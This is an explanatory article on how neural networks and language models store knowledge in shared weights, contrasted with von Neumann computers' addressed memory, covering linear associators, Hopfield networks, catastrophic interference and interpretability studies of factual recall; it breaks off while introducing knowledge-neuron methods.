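# Storing information in network weights versus separating memory from processing: neural networks, von Neumann computers and brains

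## What does it mean to keep memory and processing apart, and what does a neural network do instead?

A conventional digital computer keeps information in memory, a long row of numbered locations, and does arithmetic in a separate processor. Before the processor can use a stored number, it has to fetch it using the address of its location, which stays the same whatever the location contains. Engineers call this design the von Neumann architecture, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945. Nearly every laptop, phone and server still broadly follows it.

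An artificial neural network stores what it learns in the same numbers it uses to compute. It consists of many simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with these weights. Training stores knowledge, such as English grammar or the capital of France, by adjusting the weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights. Many neuroscientists think brains do something similar, with the strengths of the connections between nerve cells in place of weights.

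A database administrator can look up, correct or delete a record and be confident that the neighbouring records won't change. Nobody can yet do this as reliably with a fact that a language model has learned. But the contrast is easy to overstate, since nearly all neural networks run on conventional computers.

### The machine of 1945

Von Neumann set out the design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, an unfinished document about a computer that a team at the University of Pennsylvania was planning. He divided the machine into "organs" and modelled its idealised circuit elements on nerve cells. A central arithmetic part adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and a central control part puts the operations in order. The memory holds both numbers and instructions, and input and output parts move information between the memory and an outside medium such as punched cards or magnetic wire.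 Von Neumann aimed for a memory of 8,192 words of 32 binary digits each, or 32 kilobytes.

The draft circulated under von Neumann's name alone, although J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers who created the earlier ENIAC computer, did much of the work behind it. The historian Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, calls their contribution profound and reports that the argument over credit is still heated. Nobody involved disputes the draft's influence on later machines.

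In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann planned one of those machines with a memory of 4,096 locations, each storing 40 binary digits. A location would hold either one number or two instructions, which they called orders. Each order had 20 digits, with twelve for an address, just enough to identify any of the 4,096 (2¹²) locations, and eight for the kind of operation.

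Suppose that location 2,050 contains the number 0.5. The accumulator, the register in which the arithmetic unit builds up its results, contains 0.25. Another register, the control counter, contains 100, and the first order at location 100 means "add the number at location 2,050 to the accumulator". The machine then goes through these steps:

1. Fetch: the control copies the 100 from its counter into the switching circuits, which select location 100. The pair of orders there travels to a transfer register beside the memory and from there into the control. The counter goes up to 101, ready for the next pair.
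2. Decode: the twelve address digits of the first order set the switches for location 2,050. The operation digits put a voltage on one particular wire, and this starts the circuits for addition.
3. Execute: the 0.5 travels from location 2,050 to the transfer register, and the arithmetic unit adds it to the accumulator, which now contains 0.75.

The control carries out the second order of the pair in the same way and goes on to location 101. A later order may store the 0.75 in memory.

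The order contains the address 2,050 but not the number stored there, 0.5. If an earlier step had put 0.1 at that location, the same order would have added 0.1. Burks and colleagues used this by including another kind of order, which replaces the address inside an order with a newly computed one, so that one sequence of orders can work through data in many locations. Writing, like reading, affects only the addressed location, so storing a new number at 2,050 changes neither the other 4,095 locations nor the adding circuit.

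### Stored programs and separate memories

This machine keeps instructions and data in the same memory, an idea called the stored program, and it separates that memory from the processor. People often treat these two ideas as one.

The stored program is possible because instructions can be written as numbers and kept in a memory that holds numbers. According to Haigh, von Neumann expected the data for his problems to need a memory of unprecedented size and the program code to be small by comparison, so using one set of mechanisms for both would keep the machine simple. The 1945 draft tentatively calls it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". It kept a marker in every word to distinguish instructions from numbers, and it let a program overwrite only the address part of an instruction. The phrase "stored program" came later, from an IBM team that in 1949 needed a name for programs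 held in electronic memory rather than wired up on a plugboard. Haigh thinks the phrase has since gathered so many meanings that historians should drop it. He treats the separation of memory from control and arithmetic as a different idea, which belongs to the von Neumann architecture proper.

A computer can separate instructions from data without separating memory from processing. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine of the 1940s, read its instructions from punched tape and kept its data in counters inside the unit that did the arithmetic. Engineers later used the name "Harvard architecture" for any design with separate memories and pathways for instructions and data, which is common in small control chips and signal processors. Most current processors are a mixture, with separate small, fast memories for instructions and data backed by one large main memory that holds both.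 These variants matter little for a comparison with neural networks, because a modern Harvard-style chip also has to fetch a number from an address before it can calculate with it.

### Units, weights and training

Interest in a different kind of machine revived in the 1980s. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people, who are neither quicker nor more precise than computers, were far better at recognising objects, understanding language and retrieving from memory whatever the context calls for. The classic answer from artificial intelligence was that computers lacked the right software. Shortly before, in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) had described a model with a different basis, a large collection of simple processing elements that excite and inhibit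 one another through modifiable connections. Processing consisted of forming patterns of activity over those elements.

The arithmetic of a single unit is short. Take a unit with three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and one further learned number b, the bias. Its output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where f is a fixed function. A common choice leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let the weights be 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias −0.1. For the inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and so the output is 1.1. This output is the unit's activation, a temporary value that lasts only while the network processes one input. For the inputs 1.0, 0 and 1.0 the same weights give an activation of 1.0.

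The unit stores only its weights between inputs (counting the bias as one of them), and it multiplies its inputs by those same weights. It has no separate step for retrieving stored information before using it.

The 0.5 at location 2,050 also became a term in a sum, but only because an order selected it and specified addition. The other stored numbers played no part, and a different order could have used the same 0.5 differently. In the unit, every weight takes part for every input, and the weights determine which function the unit computes. The weights therefore act as data and, in part, as a program. Burks and colleagues remarked that in a special-purpose machine the instructions are part of the device's structure, and a trained network resembles such a machine more than it resembles their general-purpose one.

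The weights come from gradient descent rather than from a programmer. This procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with a desired output and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the unit above should have produced 1.5 for its first set of inputs, and take half the squared error as the quantity to reduce. The gradient for each weight, meaning the rate at which this quantity changes as the weight changes, is the output error times the corresponding input. The error is 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4, so the three gradients are −0.4, −0.2 and −0.8, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.84, −0.38 and 0.38 and the bias to −0.06. The output for the same inputs is now 1.35, which is closer to 1.5.

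The step also changes the output for the inputs 1.0, 0 and 1.0 from 1.0 to 1.16, even though the training example contained no information about them. Such changes sometimes help, because similar inputs often call for similar answers, but they sometimes do damage. They don't occur in the machine of 1946, where writing to one location doesn't change the others.

A layer is a group of units that work side by side, usually on the same inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, which can be written as a table of numbers, or matrix, W. The layer computes f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs and b is the list of biases. Its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The training procedure works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. After training, developers usually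 freeze the weights, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

### The minimum about transformers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a number, which the model first uses to pick a row from a learned table. The row is a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. This step is a look-up by address, and it is the one place where a standard transformer resembles a von Neumann computer. The vector is only a starting description of the token, which the model's later steps then process.

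The vector at each token position passes through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a block does this to the vector x at one position:

x ← x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

At any depth, then, x is a running sum of the starting vector and everything that the layers have contributed so far.

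Attention lets one position draw information from others. The layer multiplies the vector at every position by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position's query against the keys of the positions up to and including its own, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. With two positions scoring 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the information comes from the higher-scoring position. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies the function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, so it consists of the same kind of units as the worked example.

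After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Training largely adjusts all these matrices together, by gradient descent, to raise the probability of the token that came next in real text.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". Its vectors go through the same stack of matrices as those of any other sentence, and a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability at the end. No instruction fetches a record about France at any stage. Some large models send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights, but they choose among large blocks of weights, each of which serves many different tokens.

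### The network and the computer that runs it

The network described so far is a mathematical object, consisting of matrices and a rule for multiplying by them. In practice, a computer with an addressable memory does the multiplications. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, and each weight is stored at a specific location. The processor fetches the weights, multiplies and adds, and moving the weights takes considerable time and energy. Most models run on graphics processors, which do thousands of multiplications at once. Haigh counts doing one operation at a time as part of the von Neumann architecture, so graphics processors depart from it in that respect, but they still fetch weights from a memory.

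A network has no addressed memory for what it has learned, even though each of its weights is stored at an address in the computer. In a database, one location can hold the name of a capital city, or a pointer to it. The location of a weight may hold the number 0.0137, which is one factor among billions and is used in the model's calculations about France, about chemistry and about where to put a comma. The addresses of the weights are also arbitrary. Software can load the same weights at other locations, or on another make of chip, and the model's outputs will be the same apart from rounding. By contrast, a program for the 1946 machine that contains the address 2,050 gives wrong results if somebody moves the number stored there and does not correct the program.

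How much a single weight means on its own depends on how the network represents things, which varies between neural networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representation, which uses one unit for each entity, with schemes that have no such one-to-one correspondence. In a network with local representation, an engineer could point to the unit for Paris and read its connections as a list of what the network has stored about Paris. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units or weights stands for one thing, and each unit or weight helps represent many things. Trained networks can fall anywhere between these extremes, and it takes experiments to find out where a given language model falls. Even under local representation, the computer's memory addresses would play no part in how the network recalls anything.

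Suppose a database program converts the word "France" into an address, fetches the record there and prints "Paris", and a language model produces the same word. The common summary of computing as "input, process, output" fits both systems, and someone who sees only the questions and answers may be unable to tell them apart. They differ in what an engineer must do to change the answer. In the database, she overwrites one record and leaves the lookup program unchanged. The language model has no such record, and the weights she would have to alter are also used when it answers a question about Germany.

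## How can one set of connection strengths hold many memories?

A matrix of weights can hold several memories because matrices can be added. Each memory contributes its own matrix, the network keeps only the sum, and the right input retrieves one memory from it. Researchers developed the linear associator, the simplest network of this kind, around 1970. It is small enough to check by hand, and it shows why shared weights are useful and why they are hard to edit.

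### Adding memories together

A linear associator stores pairs of patterns. One pattern, the key k, is a list of activations on the input units. The other, the value v, is the list that the output units should produce in response. To store a pair, the network adds to each weight the product of the two activations at its ends, so the weight from input j to output i grows by vᵢkⱼ. Together these products form a matrix, the outer product vkᵀ. After several pairs the total is

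W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

In *Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, Sejnowski (1988) described such models as attractive partly because the strength of each connection depends only on information available at that connection.

Recall is a single multiplication, of W by a key. It relies on the dot product of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Recall with k₁ gives

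Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

Every stored value comes back multiplied by the similarity between its own key and the key in use, measured by their dot product. If the key in use is k₁ and it has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1. If all the other keys are at right angles to k₁, their dot products with it are 0, and only v₁ remains.

Take four input units, two output units and these two pairs:

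k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, with v₁ = (2, 4)

k₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with v₂ = (6, −2)

The outer product for the first pair has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2), and the one for the second pair has the rows (3, 3, −3, −3) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Their sum W has the rows (4, 4, −2, −2) and (1, 1, 3, 3). Multiplying W by k₁ gives (4 + 4 − 2 − 2)/2 = 2 and (1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/2 = 4, which is v₁. Multiplying W by k₂ gives 6 and −2, which is v₂. Both memories are recalled perfectly, although all eight weights contribute to both. The 4 in the top left corner came from 1 + 3, but there is no way to tell from W alone that it didn't come from 2 + 2.

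Adding a third pair, k₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 with v₃ = (2, −2), changes the rows of W to (5, 5, −1, −3) and (0, 0, 2, 4). The new key has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the old ones, so k₁ now returns v₁ + 0.5v₃, or (3, 3) instead of (2, 4), and k₂ returns (7, −3) instead of (6, −2). The new memory is distorted most because half of each old value is added to it, so k₃ returns v₃ + 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = (6, −1) instead of (2, −2). This disturbance of one stored item by others that share its weights is called interference.

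An engineer who tries to repair one answer by hand runs into the same difficulty, because no weight in this matrix affects only one memory. If she raises the top left weight from 5 to 5.4, the first number in all three answers rises by 0.2, to 3.2, 7.2 and 6.2.

A network with four inputs can have at most four keys at right angles to one another. Larger networks do better because long random lists of numbers are nearly at right angles. With 1,000 inputs, the dot product of two random keys of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so one extra memory adds little noise. But the noise grows with the square root of the number of memories, so a hundred others together produce noise about a third as large as the value being recalled.

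Some of the damage in the small example comes from the storage rule, not from a lack of room. A matrix with the rows (4, 4, −4, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 6) recalls all three pairs exactly. The outer-product rule doesn't produce this matrix because it adds each new pair without accounting for what the matrix already returns for that key. Gradient descent does account for this, and it arrives at this matrix after repeated passes through the three pairs. A set of weights may therefore be able to hold more than a particular learning procedure can store in it.

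### A memory that repairs its cue

A linear associator also cannot clean up an unclear input. If the input is 60 per cent one key and 40 per cent another, the output is the same mixture of the two values, which is generally meaningless. The physicist John Hopfield noted this problem in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), where he proposed an alternative. He wanted a content-addressable memory, which a user searches with part of an item, or something similar to it, instead of an address. In his example, the surname "Wannier" and the year might be enough to retrieve the whole reference for a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and an ideal memory would cope with the misspelling "Vannier".

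In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other, and the outputs feed back as inputs. A simple version gives each unit a state x of either +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, the network sets the weight between units i and j to

Tᵢⱼ = the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all stored patterns

with no connection from a unit to itself. This is the linear associator's rule again, with each pattern serving as its own key and value. Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one.

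To recall a pattern, the user sets the units to the cue. The units then update one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies every other unit's state by the weight connecting them, adds up the results, and sets its own state to +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

Suppose eight units store the patterns

p = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

q = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

Unit 1 then has a weight of 2 from unit 2, −2 from each of units 7 and 8, and zero from the rest. If the network starts from p with the first entry wrong, unit 1 is at −1. Its sum is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6, which is positive, so the unit switches to +1. The other seven units already match the signs of their sums, so the network has restored p and stops changing.

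Hopfield explained why such a network settles at all by defining a quantity that he treated like the energy of a physical system:

E = −½ × the sum of Tᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j, counting each pair in both orders

When one unit switches, E changes by minus the product of the unit's change in state and its weighted sum. The unit always switches towards the sign of that sum, so the product is positive and E falls. In the example, E drops from −12 to −24. The network has finitely many states, so E cannot keep falling for ever, and the network ends in a state where no unit switches. This argument requires the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i, although Hopfield's simulations with unequal weights usually settled too. If E is pictured as height in a landscape, the stored patterns lie at the bottoms of valleys and a damaged cue starts on a slope.

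The network recalls a stored pattern less reliably as the cue differs more from it. Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units, each with the value 0 or 1, that stored five patterns. A cue that differed from the nearest pattern in five places or fewer led back to it more than 90 per cent of the time, but a cue that differed in twelve places did so only about 20 per cent of the time. When he started the network from random states, about 85 per cent of the trials ended in a stored pattern, 5 per cent ended very close to one, and 10 per cent ended in stable states that nobody had stored and that had no obvious meaning.

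### How many patterns fit

For each unit, the pattern being recalled contributes a signal proportional to N, the number of units. The other patterns contribute random noise that grows with the square root of the product of N and their number. Recall therefore depends on the ratio of patterns to units. In Hopfield's networks of 100 units, five random patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, the network recalled about half with fewer than five wrong units, while the rest drifted to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

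Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate the limit, which is about 138 patterns for every 1,000 units. Their figure applies to very large networks of +1 and −1 units that use Hopfield's storage rule, and they allowed a small percentage of wrong units in each recalled pattern. They also assumed that the patterns were random and unrelated, which actual memories seldom are. Hopfield tested similar patterns by storing eight patterns in a network of 100 units and making two of the patterns close to each other. When these two differed in 30 places, both usually survived. At 20 differences they were still distinct but had shifted, and at 10 they often merged into one.

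Hopfield found that storing too many patterns in his network makes all of them irretrievable, unless the network has some way of losing old ones. He suggested limiting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and ignoring any change that would take it outside that range. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the recent ones remain retrievable.

Thomas Cover had found a higher limit in 1965 for a different task. A perceptron, in its simplest form, is a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold and answers yes or no. Cover found that it can learn to classify two random patterns per weight when the correct answers are assigned by coin toss.

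A perceptron with two weights shows where the figure of two patterns per weight comes from. Each pattern is a point on a plane, and the weights define a straight line through the centre, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If the line turns through a full circle, it passes each of four points twice. The set of answers therefore changes eight times, and the perceptron can produce eight of the sixteen possible sets. For any number of weights N, exactly half of the possible sets of answers to 2N patterns are achievable. In large networks, the achievable share falls abruptly around 2N patterns. With 1,000 weights, suitable values almost certainly exist for 1,800 random patterns and almost certainly don't for 2,200.

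Cover's limit is for a unit that gives one yes-or-no answer per pattern, whereas Hopfield's network has to reproduce all N entries of each pattern. The limit also allows weights of unlimited precision. Each unit in a Hopfield network is a threshold unit with N − 1 inputs, so by Cover's limit a better choice of weights could make nearly 2N random patterns stable, about fourteen times as many as 0.138N. But storing that many would leave no margin for errors in the input, so the network could no longer recover patterns from damaged cues, and the two directions of a connection would need different weights.

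Measuring storage in bits, or yes-or-no choices, shows more clearly how much capacity the simple rule loses. Hopfield also tried reducing every weight to its sign, so that each could hold at most one bit. His 100-unit network then stored roughly 1,250 bits in about 5,000 separate weights, or a quarter of a bit per weight, compared with Cover's two bits per weight. These figures do not apply to language models, whose training text is far from random, so researchers have to measure the capacity of those models by experiment.

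### The connectionist account of 1986

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues, 1986) turned ideas like these into a general theory of human thought that became known as connectionism. On this view, long-term knowledge consists of connection strengths. The connections allow the network to produce a memory's pattern again when given a suitable cue, but the pattern doesn't exist anywhere between recalls. The rest of the theory's account of memory follows from this claim: a person can recall a memory from any sufficiently large part of its content, knowledge about one thing spreads to similar things, and damage weakens memories gradually instead of deleting some of them.

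A network can do some of this without distributed representation. *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory*, an encyclopedia article, describes a network that McClelland built in 1981 to store information about a group of people, with a separate unit for each item. Because activity spread between connected units, the network could find a person from a few properties, fill in missing details and generalise. Hinton and colleagues accepted that such a local scheme is easy to understand, but they objected to the common assumption that this makes it the best way to use parallel hardware.

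The main advantage of distributed storage is that damage weakens memories gradually. If a linear associator with 1,000 inputs loses a random tenth of its weights, each output adds up about 900 products instead of 1,000, so each key retrieves its stored value at roughly nine tenths strength, with some extra noise. A database that lost a tenth of its memory locations would lose about a tenth of its records and keep the others perfectly. In a network with one unit per memory, losing a unit likewise erases its memory completely. Katz, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *A programmable neural virtual machine based on a fast store-erase learning rule*, still list this lack of fault tolerance as an engineering argument against local representation.

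Hopfield tested more drastic damage by removing one of the two connections between every pair of units, which is half of all the weights. Errors became more frequent, but the network still settled into stable states. He calculated that the ratio of signal to noise fell by a factor of √2, about as much as if he had stored twice as many patterns. A nearly full network would fail after such damage. Recall therefore degrades gradually only when the network has spare capacity, and it still collapses suddenly if too many patterns are stored.

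### The same overlap helps and harms

Generalisation comes from the same terms in the recall formula that cause interference. If the matrix holds only the first two memories and is given k₃, it returns 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = (4, 1), a mixture of the values stored for the two keys that k₃ resembles. This is often a sensible guess, but it is wrong if the correct value for k₃ is (2, −2), and storing that exception disturbs the old memories by the same factor of 0.5.

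Overlap also lets a network extract what many examples have in common. McClelland and Rumelhart applied their 1985 model to this general information as well as to specific examples. Suppose a network stores descriptions of fifty dogs, each a little different from the typical dog. The features the dogs share add up in the weights, while their peculiarities partly cancel out. The network can then respond to a typical dog that was never among its examples. Fifty separate records contain the same information, but a program has to compare them to find what the dogs have in common.

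Designers could remove all interference by giving every item a key at right angles to the others, so that the dot product of any two different keys is zero. But the network could not then generalise from one key to another, so what it learned about one dog would not carry over to another.

Most training uses gradient descent rather than adding outer products, so the order of the examples matters. If the matrix with two perfect memories is trained on the third pair alone until k₃ returns exactly (2, −2), the answer to k₁ moves from (2, 4) to (1, 2.5), and the answer to k₂ from (6, −2) to (5, −3.5). The matrix that satisfies all three pairs still exists, but training on the newest pair alone doesn't lead to it.

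### Adding ones, then adding twos

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this can be in a network with an intermediate layer. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network for a replication and describe its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 intermediate units and 24 output units, giving 2,600 weights apart from the biases. Each of the two digits in a problem had twelve input units, and the arithmetical operation had four. A digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 3 and 4 shared two units, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none. The output units encoded the tens and ones digits of the answer in the same way.

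McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on sums that contained a one, such as 1 + 3 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on sums that contained a two, testing it on the ones from time to time. After one pass through the twos, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100 to 57 per cent, and after two passes to 30 per cent. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research on the problem, reports that each set had 17 sums and that accuracy on the ones fell to 20 per cent within the first five passes, 1 per cent after five more, and zero by the fifteenth.

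People don't forget in this way when they learn similar material in sequence. French compares the result with a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and lost the old pairs only gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's failure catastrophic interference to distinguish it from this ordinary interference. French writes that connectionists had always known that new learning would disturb old knowledge, but had not realised how badly. He traces the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise and degrade gradually. One leading proposal for how brains avoid the problem involves a division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

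The addition network's collapse came from teaching the sums in separate blocks, not from a lack of capacity. McCloskey and Cohen had taught it all the sums of the digits from 1 to 9 by mixing the problems at random. Hetherington and Seidenberg found much the same interference with 13, 25 or 50 intermediate units.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also doubted that the old sums were gone. Their replication used 16 problems in each set and averaged five runs. The number of ones sums answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then trained the network on ones and threes together. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were equally difficult but new to it. Three passes raised the score on the ones from 12.5 to 86.3 per cent, and five passes raised it to 97.5. The weights had evidently kept some information about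 the ones that did not show up when the answers were tested. According to French, later work found cases in which much less survived.

If a few reminders can restore old knowledge, a training schedule that includes reminders should prevent most of the loss. Hetherington and Seidenberg phased in the twos, threes, fours and fives while slowly phasing out the ones, which they thought was closer to how schools teach arithmetic than McCloskey and Cohen's strict blocks. The network still answered 91 per cent of the ones correctly after 2,730 further trials on other problems. This supports their view that the training schedule made the original result look worse than it had to be. It doesn't show that a network can keep an old set while learning a new one if it never sees the old set again, and they did not claim to have settled the general question.

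Researchers who wanted to do without reminders mostly tried to reduce overlap. French's method strengthened the few most active intermediate units for each pattern and weakened the others, so that different patterns used more nearly separate sets of weights. This reduced forgetting considerably when there were not too many patterns. But networks with such sparse codes generalised less well to new examples and were worse at telling patterns apart. The trade-off is not absolute. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another of his techniques, in which a second network learned a typical pattern, or prototype, for each category. The main network then formed representations that were close to the right prototype but well separated from the previous pattern, and forgetting decreased significantly.

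Katz and colleagues took separation further in their 2019 network, which runs programs written in a simple computer language. It stores each program by changing its weights and can add new programs without erasing earlier ones. The researchers assign every symbol a random pattern of activity, and in a large layer such patterns barely overlap. Shared weights can therefore behave much like a conventional computer's memory if the designers choose the patterns for that purpose. But random patterns carry no information about which symbols have similar meanings, so the network lacks the overlap between related symbols that would support generalisation.

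McRae and Hetherington found a remedy that keeps the overlap, which is to train the network first on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Catastrophic interference then disappeared when the network learned further items from that domain. According to French, the sample already teaches the network the domain's regularities, so new items resemble old ones and need only small changes to the weights. This should help a network learn another regular English verb, but it should help much less with an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a capital city, which no regularity predicts.

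## Where in a language model is a fact held, and how is it recalled?

A transformer is much larger than a linear associator and applies its weights in dozens of layers, so the weights behind one fact could be almost anywhere. Since about 2020, researchers have searched for them by reading the vectors that pass between layers, and by switching off parts of a model to see which questions it can no longer answer. Most of the early experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. The experiments showed fairly clearly how such models recall a fact, but where they store it is much less certain.

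### Assembling a name

The last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" is "Wales", which on its own is the name of a country. Since attention uses no later positions, this is also the first position at which the model can put the whole name together. In 2024 Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the vector there, layer by layer. Their technique inserts the vector into a separate run of a language model, which then generates a description of whatever the vector represents. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce the result:

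| Layer | Description generated from the vector at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), the first wife of Prince Charles |

The description changes from a country to a title at layer 4, but it doesn't identify Diana until layer 6. The model that generated the text also has information about Diana in its weights, so the dates and the marriage may come from there rather than from the vector. The table is therefore better evidence of when the vector identifies her than of what else it contains.

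A database program could look up a record directly by name, but the language model needs six layers to compute a vector that stands for Diana. Cheng and colleagues consider this a waste of layers, and they introduce DeepSeek's Engram module, which replaces some of the computation with a lookup table.

### Keys and values in the feed-forward layers

About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory made of keys and values, which are separate from the keys and values in attention. Leaving out the biases, the layer turns the vector x into

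FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

where f turns negative numbers into zero. Each key kᵢ is the list of weights leading into one unit in the middle of the layer, and the value vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. The unit's activation, f(x·kᵢ), measures how well x matches the key, and the layer adds the value to its output in that proportion.

Without f, this would be the recall formula of the linear associator. Adding f and a bias can remove weak matches from the sum. In the earlier example, the key k₃ had a dot product of 0.5 with both k₁ and k₂, and storing it made the other two answers wrong. Suppose a feed-forward layer has one unit for each of the three keys, each with a bias of −0.5, and stores the values multiplied by two. The input k₁ gives the units sums of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so their activations are 0.5, 0 and 0, and the layer returns exactly v₁. It also recalls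 v₂ and v₃ exactly. This design needs one unit per memory, and the layer outputs zero if the input's dot product with every key is 0.5 or less.

In trained layers, a single key can respond to several patterns. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, averaging 3.6 per key. In the lower layers, a key's texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

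The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the lower layers, the top word almost never matched the word that followed the text with the highest activation. The match rate increased from layer 11 upwards, but only to 3.5 per cent at most, compared with 0.0004 per cent for random guessing.

The layer usually produced its answer by summing many of its 4,096 values, rather than by retrieving a single record. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the units in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the word ranked highest by the whole layer was not ranked highest by any single value. Later researchers have still kept the key-value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula with the biases included, and its title compares the layers' own keys and values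 with what a newer, separately trained tool extracts.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed about 1,200 facts through each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", they describe three steps:

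1. The early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token, "Music".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

To test for the first step, the researchers converted the subject's vector into a ranking of words at every layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the output of early feed-forward layers, ten at a time, reduced this share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent when attention was cancelled in the same way.

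The evidence for the other steps came from blocking attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect at earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does.

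Before the extraction, when the subject's vector was converted into a ranking of words, the correct answer came only about 1,000th on average. Attention then moved it to the top. In 68 per cent of the prompts, the final answer was the top word in the contribution of at least one attention layer in GPT-2, compared with 31 per cent for the feed-forward layers. In nearly a third of the prompts no attention layer did so, which suggests that the three steps are the usual route but not the only one. Converting vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

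Attention layers carry information, but they also store some facts. Each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with their own matrices. In 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads. A search for stored facts that covers only the feed-forward layers will therefore miss some of those the model uses.

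### Looking for the weights behind one fact

Two earlier methods had suggested a more compact store. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single units that express a fact. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with 12 blocks and 3,072 units in the middle of each feed-forward layer, or 36,864 in all. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", their method works as follows:

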